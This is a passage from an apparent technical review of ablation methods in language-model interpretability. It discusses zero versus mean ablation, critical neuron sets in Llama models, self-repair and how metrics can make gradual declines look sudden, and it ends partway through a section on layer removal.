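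The evidence for the plateau explanation is indirect. The interpolation experiments move between activations that both come from real prompts, while an ablation may put the stream in a state no prompt would produce. The experiments make it plausible that a threshold could arise from plateaus, but they don't show that any published threshold did. If the explanation is right, removing components in early layers should produce more abrupt drops than an equally large shift near the output, because plateaus sharpen with depth.

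### Adding the disturbance without the removal

To test whether a drop comes only from how far ablation shifts the residual stream, an experimenter can measure the shift at some layer after k removals, then add a vector of the same length at the same place in the intact model. If the intact model still performs well, the size of the shift can't fully explain the drop. The vector's direction matters, because the model may be insensitive to most random directions. The difference between the activations for two real prompts is probably a stricter control than a random vector. It also helps to add the same vector on every input, because noise that changes with each input can drown out the signal the components carry, effectively deleting it.

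For zero ablation there is a more exact version, because zeroing a component amounts to two operations:

$$a(x) \;\longrightarrow\; a(x) - m \;\longrightarrow\; 0$$

Setting a component's output to zero subtracts its mean and also removes the differences between inputs. An experimenter can subtract only the mean, leaving those differences intact, from each component in the usual order and plot the result beside the ordinary curve. If performance collapses at the same point, the drop doesn't depend on losing what the components computed about individual inputs. The model either needed their mean output or was disrupted by its removal.

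Bair and colleagues may have found a case of this kind among the heads they set aside because removing them damaged nearly every task. One of these, in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, attends overwhelmingly to the marker that opens the text. That marker is the same for every prompt, so the head's output probably varies little. Zeroing the head still lowered the average score for writing code by 47 points. Replacing the head's output with its mean would show whether the model depends on anything more than a constant.

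### How much the choice changes published results

Pochinkov and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment, a cumulative ablation that varied only the replacement value. They removed randomly chosen attention neurons (the individual numbers inside a head's output) in steps of 10% until none were left, with three random selections for each of four models. Besides zeros and means, they tried peak ablation, which sets each neuron to its most common value. They suggest, with reasoning similar to Li and Janson's, that a neuron has a default value when nothing relevant is in the input, and that moving it away from this default adds noise on top of the lost information. They also tested resampled values, but took them from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, which puts them further from normal activity than the definition above requires.

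For the language model Mistral 7B, next-word accuracy was as follows, in percent:

| Replacement value | None removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 60.1 | 51.3 | 11.7 |
| Mean | 60.1 | 49.7 | 10.8 |
| Zero | 60.1 | 48.0 | 9.5 |
| Resampled, random tokens | 60.1 | 26.1 | 7.4 |
| Resampled, random characters | 60.1 | 27.0 | 1.0 |
| Resampled, generated text | 60.1 | 17.9 | 4.1 |

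When the removed neurons were set to zero, accuracy fell by 12 points over the first half of the removals and by 38 over the next 40%. When they were given values resampled from random characters, it fell by 33 points and then by 26. The order of removal was the same, but most of the loss came later with zeros and earlier with resampled values. Replacing neurons with zeros, means or peaks gave similar results, as expected from the formulas for the size of the shift, since Pochinkov and colleagues found that most of these neurons are centred on zero.

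The pattern doesn't hold in every model. In an image classifier, there were no statistically significant differences between zeros, means and peaks, and resampling was only somewhat worse. In RoBERTa, resampling from random tokens did far more damage than zeros, means or peaks at 50% but gave the lowest loss at 90%.

Miller and colleagues looked at the far end of the curve, where an experimenter keeps a small circuit (a group of components that supposedly performs a task) and ablates everything else. An earlier paper had reported that a circuit for the IOI task kept 87% of GPT-2's preference for the correct name over the wrong one when the remaining components were replaced with means. Resampling gave systematically lower figures, and so did ablating at every token instead of only at those the circuit leaves out. Using more prompts to compute the mean gave higher figures. Some combinations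 of these choices produced scores above 100%, and others below zero.

*Through the Looking Glass* found a similar gap in 2026. On one of its measures, zeros, means and resampled values agreed to within seven points. But in a test that kept only the circuit and replaced everything else, the model still made the same prediction in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled values. Zeros do better here because they also remove components outside the circuit that lower the prediction's score, so that score can end up higher than in the intact model.

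Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation for keep-only tests by arguing that unnatural activations should hurt performance much more often than they help. An unnatural value therefore tends to make a circuit look worse than it is, which is the safer mistake when claiming that the circuit is sufficient. In progressive ablation the same bias is a problem, because the extra damage makes the removed components look more important than they are.

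With only a few components removed, the replacement value seems to matter much less. Bair and colleagues removed their five mathematics heads from Llama 3.1 8B with both zeros and means:

| Heads removed | Replacement value | Change on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected | Zero | −40.6 ± 6.8 |
| Five selected | Mean | −36.3 ± 5.9 |
| Five random | Zero | −6.0 ± 5.8 |

The 4.3-point gap between zeros and means is smaller than the variation between repeats, and much smaller than the gap of nearly 35 points between selected and random heads. Average performance on the general benchmarks fell by 1 point in both cases. The comparison slightly favours zeros, since Bair and colleagues chose the heads by zeroing them. It supports their claim that these heads matter for mathematics. However, it covers only the endpoint at five heads, so it does not show whether the curve keeps its shape.

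Other recent checks had similar results. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, zeroed task circuits in five language models and report that their conclusions also hold with means. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and found that the first layer's MLP ranked highest for recalling facts whether the replacements were zeros, means or swapped values. The choice may hardly matter for individual weights. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damaged weight matrices in a small Gemma model and got almost the same outputs from zeros as from the matrix's overall mean, because that mean is tiny compared with the weights it replaced. Means of single rows or columns made the generated text more variable.

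These results conflict less with Li and Janson's 11% than they may appear to, because most single components have small effects. Even a large relative error in a small effect barely changes accuracy or the top of a ranking. The errors become visible when an experimenter replaces a large part of the model, and a progressive run that continues until performance collapses may well replace that much.

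### Does the threshold stay put?

A practical test is to repeat the run with a different replacement value, keeping the order, data and step size the same. If the drop comes at the same step with zeros, means and jointly refitted constants, accumulated disturbance becomes a much less likely explanation. If the drop comes later or becomes gradual with means or refitted constants, at least part of the threshold came from the replacement. A drop that appears only with zeros indicates that the model relies on something constant across the dataset. This may be a real dependence, but it isn't a dependence on information about the input.

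When components' means are close to zero, replacing their outputs with zeros is nearly the same experiment as replacing them with means, so agreement between the two is weak evidence. This is the case for most of the attention neurons that Pochinkov and colleagues studied. Comparing the length of the mean vector m with the spread of the outputs shows whether the means are close enough to zero for this to matter. If they are, resampled values or fitted constants provide a more useful comparison. The steps also have to be small enough to show whether the drop moves when the replacement changes. Michel and colleagues found a drop in BERT after removing 40% of the heads, zeroing about 14 at a time. Repeating the experiment with means, removing one head at a time around that point, would help to show how much of the 40% limit is due to the heads and how much to the zeros.

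## Why several harmless removals can end in collapse

If performance drops sharply at the same step whichever replacement value the experimenter uses, the model has probably lost something it needed. The curve doesn't show whether that was one component or a group, so the curve alone isn't enough to decide how much of the drop to attribute to the last component removed.

In the simplest case, a single component is indispensable. Removing it alone from the intact model lowers performance by as much as the whole drop, and the drop occurs when that component is removed, whatever the order of removal. Components can also back each other up, as B and C did in the toy model, so that performance drops only when the last of them is removed. A flat stretch may also be due to self-repair, in which later components compensate for a loss within the same forward pass, without retraining, until they no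 longer can.

Running out of self-repair does not necessarily cause a sharp drop. Suppose each removal lowers the score by 2 points and a later component can restore up to 6. The first three removals leave the score unchanged and each one after that lowers it by 2, so the curve bends but doesn't drop sharply. If the repairing component is removed next, the 6 points it was restoring are lost in one step, although removing it from the intact model would have left the score unchanged.

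| Cause | Cost of removing one member alone | Where the drop comes | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indispensable component | The whole drop | At that component, in every order | A jump |
| Mutual backups | Little or nothing | At whichever member goes last | A jump |
| Self-repair running out | Less than the component contributes | Once the spare capacity is gone | A bend, or a jump if a repairing component goes |

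### A single weight

Yu, Wang and colleagues described an extreme case of an indispensable component in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2025). Removing a single parameter, which they call a super weight, severely damages a language model. They found super weights in the down-projection, the matrix through which an MLP writes its result to the residual stream.

A replication, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), confirmed that these weights are critical in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. In two other models, zeroing the largest-magnitude weights had no effect, so magnitude alone doesn't identify a super weight. Yu and colleagues had found theirs from spikes in the model's activations.

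A progressive run that orders weights by magnitude could reach a super weight at almost any point. If the super weight came 500th, the curve would collapse at k = 500, and the 499 weights removed earlier might have nothing to do with it. The experimenter can check this with one extra run by restoring everything, removing only the component removed just before the collapse, and seeing whether the drop returns.

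### Four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B

The drops that Qin and colleagues report in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* mostly don't return in that test, at least in the two models where they tried it. They were looking for small groups of neurons that a language model needs to function. A neuron here is one output of one of the model's weight matrices. Most of the neurons that mattered are outputs of the down-projection, so each is a single coordinate of the vector an MLP adds to the residual stream.

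The search begins by ranking neurons by their sensitivity to noise. Qin and colleagues give the model a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, add random noise to the vectors that represent it, and record how far each neuron's output moves:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|A_s - A_s^{(i)}\right|$$

A_s is the output of neuron s on the clean passage, A_s^(i) is its output under the i-th draw of noise, and K is 100. They then zero the neurons cumulatively, most sensitive first, one per step. After each step they compute

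$$D(S) = \log_{10}\frac{\text{perplexity with the neurons in } S \text{ removed}}{\text{perplexity of the intact model}}$$

and stop when D reaches 1, a tenfold rise in perplexity. D is proportional to the rise in the average loss, so damage that adds up in the loss also adds up in D.

In 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, the search stopped after 3 to 45 neurons, and in twelve of them after five or fewer. For any one model it returned the same neurons whatever the text, as long as the text had more than about ten tokens. Qin and colleagues checked one 70-billion-parameter model on 16 passages in five languages. The neurons they found in one version of a model also caused a collapse in differently trained versions of it. (The share of all neurons that these sets represent is less informative. Qin and colleagues count 1.1 billion neurons in a model with 72 billion parameters,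 which would leave about 65 parameters per neuron, far fewer than a single MLP output uses.)

For two small models, Qin and colleagues measured every subset of the critical set. Llama-3.2-1B has four critical neurons and therefore 15 non-empty subsets:

| Neurons removed | Perplexity | D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 0 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 0.005 to 0.013 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 0.025 to 0.041 |
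| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 0.103 to 0.142 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 4.95 |

The effects of removing each of the four components alone add up to 0.04. If the damage were additive, removing all four together would raise perplexity from 17.9 to about 19.6. The actual D is 4.95, about 126 times the sum of the individual effects.

Most of the excess doesn't come from pairs either. The interaction of a set T is the part of its joint effect that no smaller subset accounts for:

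$$I(T) = \sum_{A \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|A|}\, D(A)$$

For two neurons, the interaction is D of the pair minus the two single effects. For larger sets, the alternating signs subtract the effects already counted in smaller subsets, and the interactions of all subsets add up to the total damage. In Llama-3.2-1B, the single effects contribute 0.04, the six pairs 0.08, the four triples 0.21, and the set of four 4.62. Extrapolating from measurements of all the individual neurons, pairs and triples would have predicted a perplexity of about 38.

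The table also shows which neuron takes the blame in a cumulative run. No subset of three or fewer has a D above 0.142, so by the time one neuron is left, the damage is at most 0.142. The last removal must therefore add at least 4.95 − 0.14 = 4.81, or 97% of the total, in each of the 24 possible orders. As with B and C, the threshold identifies the set and has almost nothing to say about its last member. (A Shapley average over the orders would give each neuron about a quarter.)

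Llama-3.2-3B behaves similarly, though less evenly. The effects of removing each of its four neurons alone add up to 0.014, and one of those removals slightly improves perplexity. Removing one particular group of three raises perplexity from 13.5 to 30.2, and removing all four raises it to about 387,000.

### What the four neurons have in common

Qin and colleagues describe the critical neurons as a tightly coupled circuit in which each neuron's function depends critically on input from the others. They also suggest that the remaining neurons partly compensate when one is missing. If the circuit needed all its parts, the first removal should do most of the damage. But in Llama-3.2-1B, any one of the four neurons is enough to keep perplexity below 25, as we would expect if the neurons compensate for one another.

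It is less clear what the critical neurons back up. Qin and colleagues multiplied these neurons' outputs by various factors in two 70-billion-parameter models. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has a perplexity of 5.5 when intact, halving the outputs raised perplexity only to 6.1. Cutting them to 30% raised it to 2,194, and zeroing them raised it to 3.85 million. Reversing their signs, however, raised it only to 26. In the other model, perplexity was 126 with the signs reversed and about 22,000 with the outputs zeroed.

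If the neurons mainly carried information about the input, reversing the sign of their outputs should have hurt the model at least as much as setting them to zero. The size of these outputs apparently matters more than their sign. The collapse could then come from the combined disturbance of removing several large, fairly constant values at once. Replacing each neuron's output with its mean would help test this explanation, but Qin and colleagues only zeroed or rescaled the outputs.

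They offer evidence against instability in the normalization, reporting that its values changed by exactly zero after masking. This is surprising for a model whose residual stream has lost several large coordinates. They may have compared the learned normalization weights, which masking does not change.

### When a set of 45 is not a critical set

A tenfold rise in perplexity is a crossing point in the sense of the first section, so the search can stop at 45 neurons even if perplexity never jumps. Qin and colleagues reran the search on three models with other stopping rules. In Gemma-7B, it found the same three neurons whether the rule required a sixfold rise or a rise of 20 orders of magnitude. In a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, three neurons were enough for a thousandfold rise, but a rise of ten orders of magnitude took 215.

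In Qwen2.5-32B, by contrast, a tenfold rise required removing 45 neurons, and removing up to 1,000 never produced a hundredfold rise. On a standard text collection, removing the 45 neurons raised its perplexity from 7.4 to 101. This damage was serious but far smaller than in Gemma-7B, whose perplexity rose from 10 to more than 10²¹. After the removals, Gemma-7B predicted text far worse than an even guess over its vocabulary would, while Qwen2.5-32B still predicted it much better than such a guess.

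The three largest sets, with 45, 28 and 23 neurons, belong to models whose perplexity rose less than a hundredfold. Qin and colleagues' term "sharp phase transition", which they apply to all 21 models, is doubtful for these three, because a curve that climbs slowly until it passes a tenfold increase would also produce a large set.

Some neurons in a large set may not contribute to the collapse, like D and E in the toy model. A set of 45 has about 3.5 × 10¹³ subsets, too many to measure. If removing more neurons never helps the model, the restoration test from the toy model needs only 45 runs, each restoring a different neuron. If every run prevents the collapse, no smaller subset can cause it, so the set is minimal. Qin and colleagues report testing every subset only for the two Llama models, so for the other 19 the published set sizes are upper bounds on the size of the smallest critical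 set.

The choice of ranking matters at least as much as the stopping rule. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, Qin and colleagues also removed up to 1,000 neurons in order of activation size, by gradient size, and at random. Perplexity rose only modestly each time, although removing three to seven neurons from the noise ranking was enough to make the same models collapse. Gradients probably fail because they estimate the effect of removing each neuron alone, which in Llama-3.2-1B is close to zero for all four critical neurons.

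Qin and colleagues also conclude that catastrophic failure is confined to the down-projection, but their results support this less clearly. Removing the 1,000 most noise-sensitive neurons in earlier parts of the MLPs raised the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B from 13.5 to 498. They call this degradation mild, but it is a 37-fold rise, and the main search counted a tenfold rise as collapse.

### Self-repair

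Researchers first noticed self-repair while studying the circuit for the IOI task, described in the previous section. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Wang, Variengien and colleagues found three "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name to the output. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the intact model prefers the correct name by a margin of 2.57, and ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Eight backup heads take over most of the copying.

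McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) then showed in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated an attention layer, later layers changed their behaviour and partly compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied this compensation, called self-repair, more systematically. They found neurons in late MLPs that counteract an earlier head's output, and do so less when that head is ablated. They also attributed part of self-repair to normalization, and concluded that the process is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

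Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of it does have one. Earlier studies had removed a component completely, which can't distinguish a backup that switches on from one that responds in proportion to the loss. Ahmad and colleagues varied the size of the loss instead. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they found the one or two neurons that account for about half of the verdict, and set the signal in them to a chosen strength λ. At λ = 1 the signal is intact, at 0 it is gone, and at −1 it is that of the opposite verdict. They then measured how much some later component r contributed to the correct verdict:

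$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

own_r doesn't depend on the signal, and γ_r is a fixed slope. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, because its support for the correct verdict rises as the signal weakens. Of 81 later directions in the four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. Normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation checked.

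Suppose a counterweight has own_r = 1 and γ_r = −1.5. In the intact model it contributes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so removing it improves the verdict slightly. With the signal gone, the counterweight contributes 1, so removing it does harm. The difference of 1.5 is an interaction between the counterweight and the signal, and it doesn't require a new mechanism to switch on.

Counterweights may be why removing some heads improves performance, as with the four that Michel and colleagues found in their translation model. They also make self-repair less likely to be the cause of sharp drops. A response proportional to the loss cancels a constant share of it, which makes the curve shallower but doesn't keep it flat until a breaking point. However, the response levels off past λ = −1, and Ahmad and colleagues claim the law only for signals within the natural range. They also chose the 81 directions for their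 links to words like "true" and "false", so the ratio of counterweights to other components may not hold elsewhere.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* describes the name-copying circuit differently, with backup heads that are dormant until ablation activates them. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads their method could reach in that circuit follow the straight-line law, all as counterweights. Under both accounts, the second removal can do more damage than it would have alone, so a progressive run can't distinguish between them, but varying the strength of the ablation can.

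Whichever account is right, the joint dependence in this circuit is mild. The joint damage was nearly twice the sum of the separate effects, compared with 126 times in Llama-3.2-1B, though on a different measure of damage. The documented cases of self-repair are therefore a doubtful explanation for the collapses that Qin and colleagues found.

Training can also turn a joint dependence on two components into a dependence mostly on one. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed two attention heads in Pythia-14M, a very small language model, that help it tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words. At training step 2,000, ablating both heads disrupted the layer's output far more than ablating either alone. By the last checkpoints, ablating one particular head disrupted it nearly as much as ablating both.

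### Finding the other members

Once part of a critical set is known, the rest is easier to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures how much each candidate's effect on the output grows when a known set S is already missing:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed alone})$$

Here 𝓔 is the size of the change in the model's output. In the name-copying circuit, with the three main heads as S, a backup head ranked above an unrelated head 94% of the time. The best score computed on the intact model reached 67%. When the experimenters replaced S with other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, which is worse than chance. The growth therefore depends on which heads are missing, not only on how much the model is disturbed. When the experimenters removed the main heads and froze the backups at their usual outputs,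 performance fell sharply, which is good evidence that the backups compensate for the missing heads.

The growth score includes interactions of every order between the candidate and S, and it takes only two runs over the data per candidate plus two shared ones. But the experimenter has to supply S. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the second of the critical neurons has an effect of 0.009 alone, 0.025 after one other neuron has been removed, 0.10 after two and 4.83 after three. The effect grows at each stage, but an experimenter who knew only one of the four neurons would have to notice a difference of 0.016 among a great many neurons.

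SPEX and ProxySPEX, two search methods from 2025, don't need a known set of parts to start from. They run the model many times with random subsets of its parts removed and estimate interactions from the results, assuming that only a few interactions are large. ProxySPEX makes these estimates by fitting decision trees to the results. Both methods can look for interactions among three or more parts, which a linear regression on random subsets can't identify as interactions.

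The size of the set they could find in practice depends partly on how often all its members are missing together. If each component is absent with probability p, all m members are absent in a fraction pᵐ of the runs. At p = ½, that is one run in 16 for a set of four, but one in 3.5 × 10¹³ for a set of 45. Masking half of a whole model would also destroy it for other reasons, so the search has to begin with a shortlist, such as the top 20 neurons in a noise ranking. ProxySPEX also relies on large interactions being accompanied by detectable interactions among smaller subsets of the same components. These exist in Llama-3.2-1B, but the pair interactions are only 0.011 to 0.016, against 4.62 for the full set.

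### Five neurons or twelve hundred

A collapse that comes late may still depend on very few components. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro removed neurons from two models that describe pictures, each with about 7 billion parameters. On photographs of cars, LLaVA-1.5 collapsed after the fifth neuron was removed, and InstructBLIP after about the 1,200th.

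The earlier removals were harmless on only one of the two measures. Over LLaVA's first four removals, perplexity stayed level, but the score for how well the text matched the picture fell from 31 to 21. At the fifth, perplexity rose to nearly 4,000 times its original value. InstructBLIP's matching score fell similarly, from 30 to 20, over its first 1,100 removals, but its perplexity at collapse was only 38 times the original.

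Lu and colleagues conclude that InstructBLIP is the more robust model. But they ranked the two models' neurons differently, using activation size for LLaVA and activation size multiplied by the gradient for InstructBLIP. A model collapses when the last member of its critical set is removed, so the position of the collapse depends on where the ranking puts that member. Suppose InstructBLIP also has a critical set of five neurons, but its ranking puts them at places 1, 2, 3, 40 and 1,150. If neurons are removed 100 at a time, the collapse would appear at 1,200.

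The variation between kinds of object is at least compatible with this. LLaVA collapsed after losing the same five neurons for all ten kinds. InstructBLIP's threshold ranged from 1,200 neurons for cars to 10,600 for trains, but both the ranking and the test pictures changed with the object. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that removing their sets of neurons is enough to cause collapse, but that the sets may not be minimal.

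A few dozen more runs could narrow down which neurons form the critical set. With all 1,200 neurons off, the experimenter restores half of them. If the model recovers, that half contains at least one member of the critical set, and if not, the other half should. Repeated halving isolates one member in about 11 runs. The experimenter then keeps that neuron off and searches the rest in the same way, so finding a set of five would take roughly 55 runs. This works only if there is a single critical set. If several sets are off at once, restoring a member of one may not make the model recover.

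### Collapse without backups or repair

Harmless removals can also add up to a failure when every component contributes independently. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, considers a model that chooses between two answers by the sign of a score s(x). Each component i adds an amount c_i(x) to that score, so removing a set S leaves

$$s_S(x) = s(x) - \sum_{i \in S} c_i(x)$$

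If a model answers correctly exactly when its score is positive, its answer stays correct as long as the removed contributions add up to less than the original score, s(x). For example, if the score is 1 and three components each contribute 0.4, removing them one at a time lowers the score to 0.6, 0.2 and then −0.2. The answer changes at the third removal, although each removal lowers the score by the same amount. Khemais points out that this can look like self-repair even though no repair takes place, because removing any one component alone doesn't change the answer.

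Independent contributions probably don't explain the collapse in Llama-3.2-1B. Removing the last of the four neurons raises the average loss by about 11. For the other three to have contributed as much without their removal noticeably raising the loss, the intact model would have to favour the right token by a very large margin almost everywhere. Its average loss is 2.9, so on many tokens it can't have such a margin.

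The theory also describes what a model does after it collapses. Suppose two inputs need scores of opposite sign, and the intact model gives them 4 and −2. If the removed components supplied the entire difference between the two scores, and their contributions average to zero over the pair, both scores become the mean, 1. The model now gives the same answer to both inputs, so it gets exactly one wrong, and the sign of the mean determines which. Khemais proves that both scores become the mean if and only if these two conditions hold.

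Trained networks meet the conditions only approximately. Khemais tested five small transformers on a recall task where the model sees a symbol and must look up its partner. A marker indicates whether to take the symbol literally or decode it first. Across 39 combinations of network and removed components, a version of the theorem with tolerances guaranteed collapse on 10% of input pairs, but 44.5% collapsed.

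The simple theory fails to match the network mainly because components aren't independent. Removing a head changes the input to the MLP in the same layer, and therefore what the MLP contributes. The larger this interaction was, the less often the theory predicted the damaged network's answer (rank correlation −0.83). In the first 14 combinations, a cutoff on the interaction seemed to separate the theory's successes from its failures. When Khemais applied the same cutoff to all 39 combinations, nine violated it, so he withdrew the claim of a threshold and kept the correlation.

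Removing more components can sometimes undo damage. In one of the five networks, removing a single head made the network decode symbols it should have taken literally on 93% of the literal inputs. Removing the MLP in the same layer as well brought accuracy on those inputs back to 99.7%, but the network then took coded symbols literally 97.7% of the time. The shortcut for checking a set of 45 neurons assumes that removing more never undoes damage. Where that assumption fails, restoring neurons one at a time from the full set could miss a smaller subset that does the same damage.

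## Gradual declines that look sudden and sudden drops that look gradual

In Khemais's example of three equal contributions, each removal weakens the answer equally, but the answer flips at the third. The flip is sudden only because an answer counts as either right or wrong. A strict scoring rule like this can make a steady decline look like a collapse. The shape of an ablation curve also depends on what the experimenter averages before plotting, since the average of many sudden drops can look gradual.

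### Twenty tokens that all have to be right

Suppose a task has a 20-token answer and only an exact match counts. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens | Log-probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
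| 0.95 | 36% | 1 | −1.0 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 | −2.1 |
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 | −4.5 |

If these rows are four successive points on an ablation curve, the exact-match score falls by 46 points at the first step, while the chance of getting each token right falls by only 4. At the last step, the exact-match score falls by 11 points and the per-token chance by 10. The exact-match curve is therefore steepest where the per-token chance changed least, and an experimenter who read that curve literally would blame the wrong component.

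However, exact matching produces a plateau followed by a drop only if the loss accelerates. If every removal adds the same amount to the loss per token, the score shrinks by the same factor each time, so the curve is steepest at the start. If the loss instead starts at 0.001 per token and doubles with each removal, the exact-match score runs 98, 96, 92, 85, 73, 53, 28, 8 and 1%. This looks like a plateau followed by a collapse, but the largest fall is 25 points and the falls on either side of it are about 20. It is hard to get a drop confined to one removal from exact matching if the underlying loss changes smoothly.

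Multiple-choice tests distort the curve differently, because the score depends only on which option the model gives the highest probability. Suppose the right option on every question leads a single rival by between 0.09 and 0.12 in probability, and each removal cuts that lead by 0.03. Accuracy stays at 100% for three removals and falls to zero at the fourth. If the leads are instead spread evenly from 0 to 0.6, each removal lowers accuracy by 5 points. So a steady decline looks sudden on a multiple-choice test only if the right option loses its lead on many questions at about the same time.

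### The argument about emergent abilities

This argument became well known in 2023, when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, applied it to emergent abilities. These are tasks at which small language models fail and larger models of the same family succeed, apparently all at once. Schaeffer and his co-authors supposed that the loss per token, ℓ, falls smoothly as a power of the number of parameters N:

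$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \text{accuracy} \approx e^{-L\,\ell(N)}, \qquad \text{wrong tokens} \approx L\left(1 - e^{-\ell(N)}\right)$$

Here L is the length of the answer, and c > 0 and α < 0 are constants. The accuracy formula assumes that the model gets each token right or wrong independently. The paper acknowledges that this is untrue, but the approximation reproduces the general shape of the published curves. The plateau comes from plotting N on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances multiply the loss by a constant factor, as in the doubling example.

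Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored real outputs from four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose abruptly with model size, while the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. The smaller models had seemed unable to do the arithmetic, but a larger test set showed that they got some answers right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either multiple-choice or exact-match scoring. They also produced apparent emergence in image networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

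Besides the metric, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" attributes apparent jumps in ability to using test sets too small to measure low scores and to testing too few large models. Ablation has similar problems when the prompt set is small or the gaps between measured values of k are large.

### Transitions that continuous measures still show

Schaeffer and colleagues allowed that some jumps could be genuine discontinuities rather than artefacts, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) points out. Researchers later looked for transitions that persist when the metric changes.

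Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared them by training loss instead of size. On MMLU, one of their multiple-choice tests, accuracy stayed at the guessing level of 25% until the training loss fell to about 2.2, and then it climbed. The probability the models gave to the right option, a continuous measure, began to rise at the same loss.

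A second continuous measure, the Brier score, began to improve earlier. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. Uniform guessing, with 25% on each of four options, scores (0.75)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75, and the models did no better than that until the loss reached 2.2. Before then, the score probably improved because the models made fewer confident mistakes, not because they picked the right option more often.

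Du and colleagues found a turning point after which performance climbs gradually, so it is a bend. The equivalent in an ablation would be a steady decline that levels off at chance, not a sharp drop.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found something closer to a jump. They trained the same small transformer on addition 200 times, varying only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40. At many model sizes, the copies fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't.

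Exact-match scoring might have created the two clusters, so Zhao and her co-authors also recorded the loss on the worst token of each answer and averaged it over answers. This is a natural continuous counterpart to exact matching, because a single wrong token makes an answer fail to match. The two clusters were still present under this measure.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the choice of metric explains some reported transitions but not all. They consider it an open question which of the others reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

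### What carries over to ablation

All of this concerns models of different sizes or at different stages of training, whereas an ablation compares one trained model with damaged versions of itself. Scoring works the same way in both cases, since it depends only on the outputs, but in an ablation we can't assume that the underlying loss changes smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues had good reason to assume this, because researchers had measured smooth scaling laws for the loss in many model families. There is no comparable law for removing components. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the last of the four critical neurons raises the average loss per token by about 11 in a single step. The loss is a continuous measure, so exact matching or multiple-choice scoring can't be responsible for that jump.

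The replies don't apply to ablation curves either, because a real transition during training is no evidence that a threshold in an ablation curve is real. Each curve needs its own check with a continuous measure.

Even a continuous measure can change sharply without a sharp change in any one component. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on attention heads that learn to continue repeated sequences. Many heads developed this behaviour gradually and their contributions were largely additive, yet the model's overall performance improved abruptly.

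### Removing layers from Llama-2

The most direct evidence on metrics in ablation comes from a 2024 experiment on models that are now several generations old. (A later section covers newer work on layers.) Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole layers from seven language models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers. For each number n, they looked for the block of n consecutive layers that changed the direction of the residual stream least:

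$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x_{\text{in}} \cdot x_{\text{out}}}{\lVert x_{\text{in}}\rVert\,\lVert x_{\text{out}}\rVert}\right)$$

x_in and x_out are the stream's vectors for the last token before and after the block, and d is averaged over many texts. They deleted the block with the smallest d and passed the stream straight on to the next layer, which amounts to replacing everything the block adds with zero. Because they chose the block afresh for each n, the layers missing at n = 10 need not all be missing at n = 11. The result is therefore close to an ablation curve but not strictly a cumulative one.

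They measured the models before and after healing, which here meant fine-tuning a small number of added weights on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. The measures were accuracy on MMLU and on a yes-or-no reading test called BoolQ, and loss on other text from the same collection.

MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat and then fell sharply to the guessing level. The collapse came after the removal of 45 to 55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. BoolQ accuracy behaved similarly. Healing postponed the collapse slightly but did not prevent it. The loss gave a different picture:

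| Measure | Before healing | After healing |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | Flat, then a sharp fall to chance | Flat, then a sharp fall to chance, slightly later |
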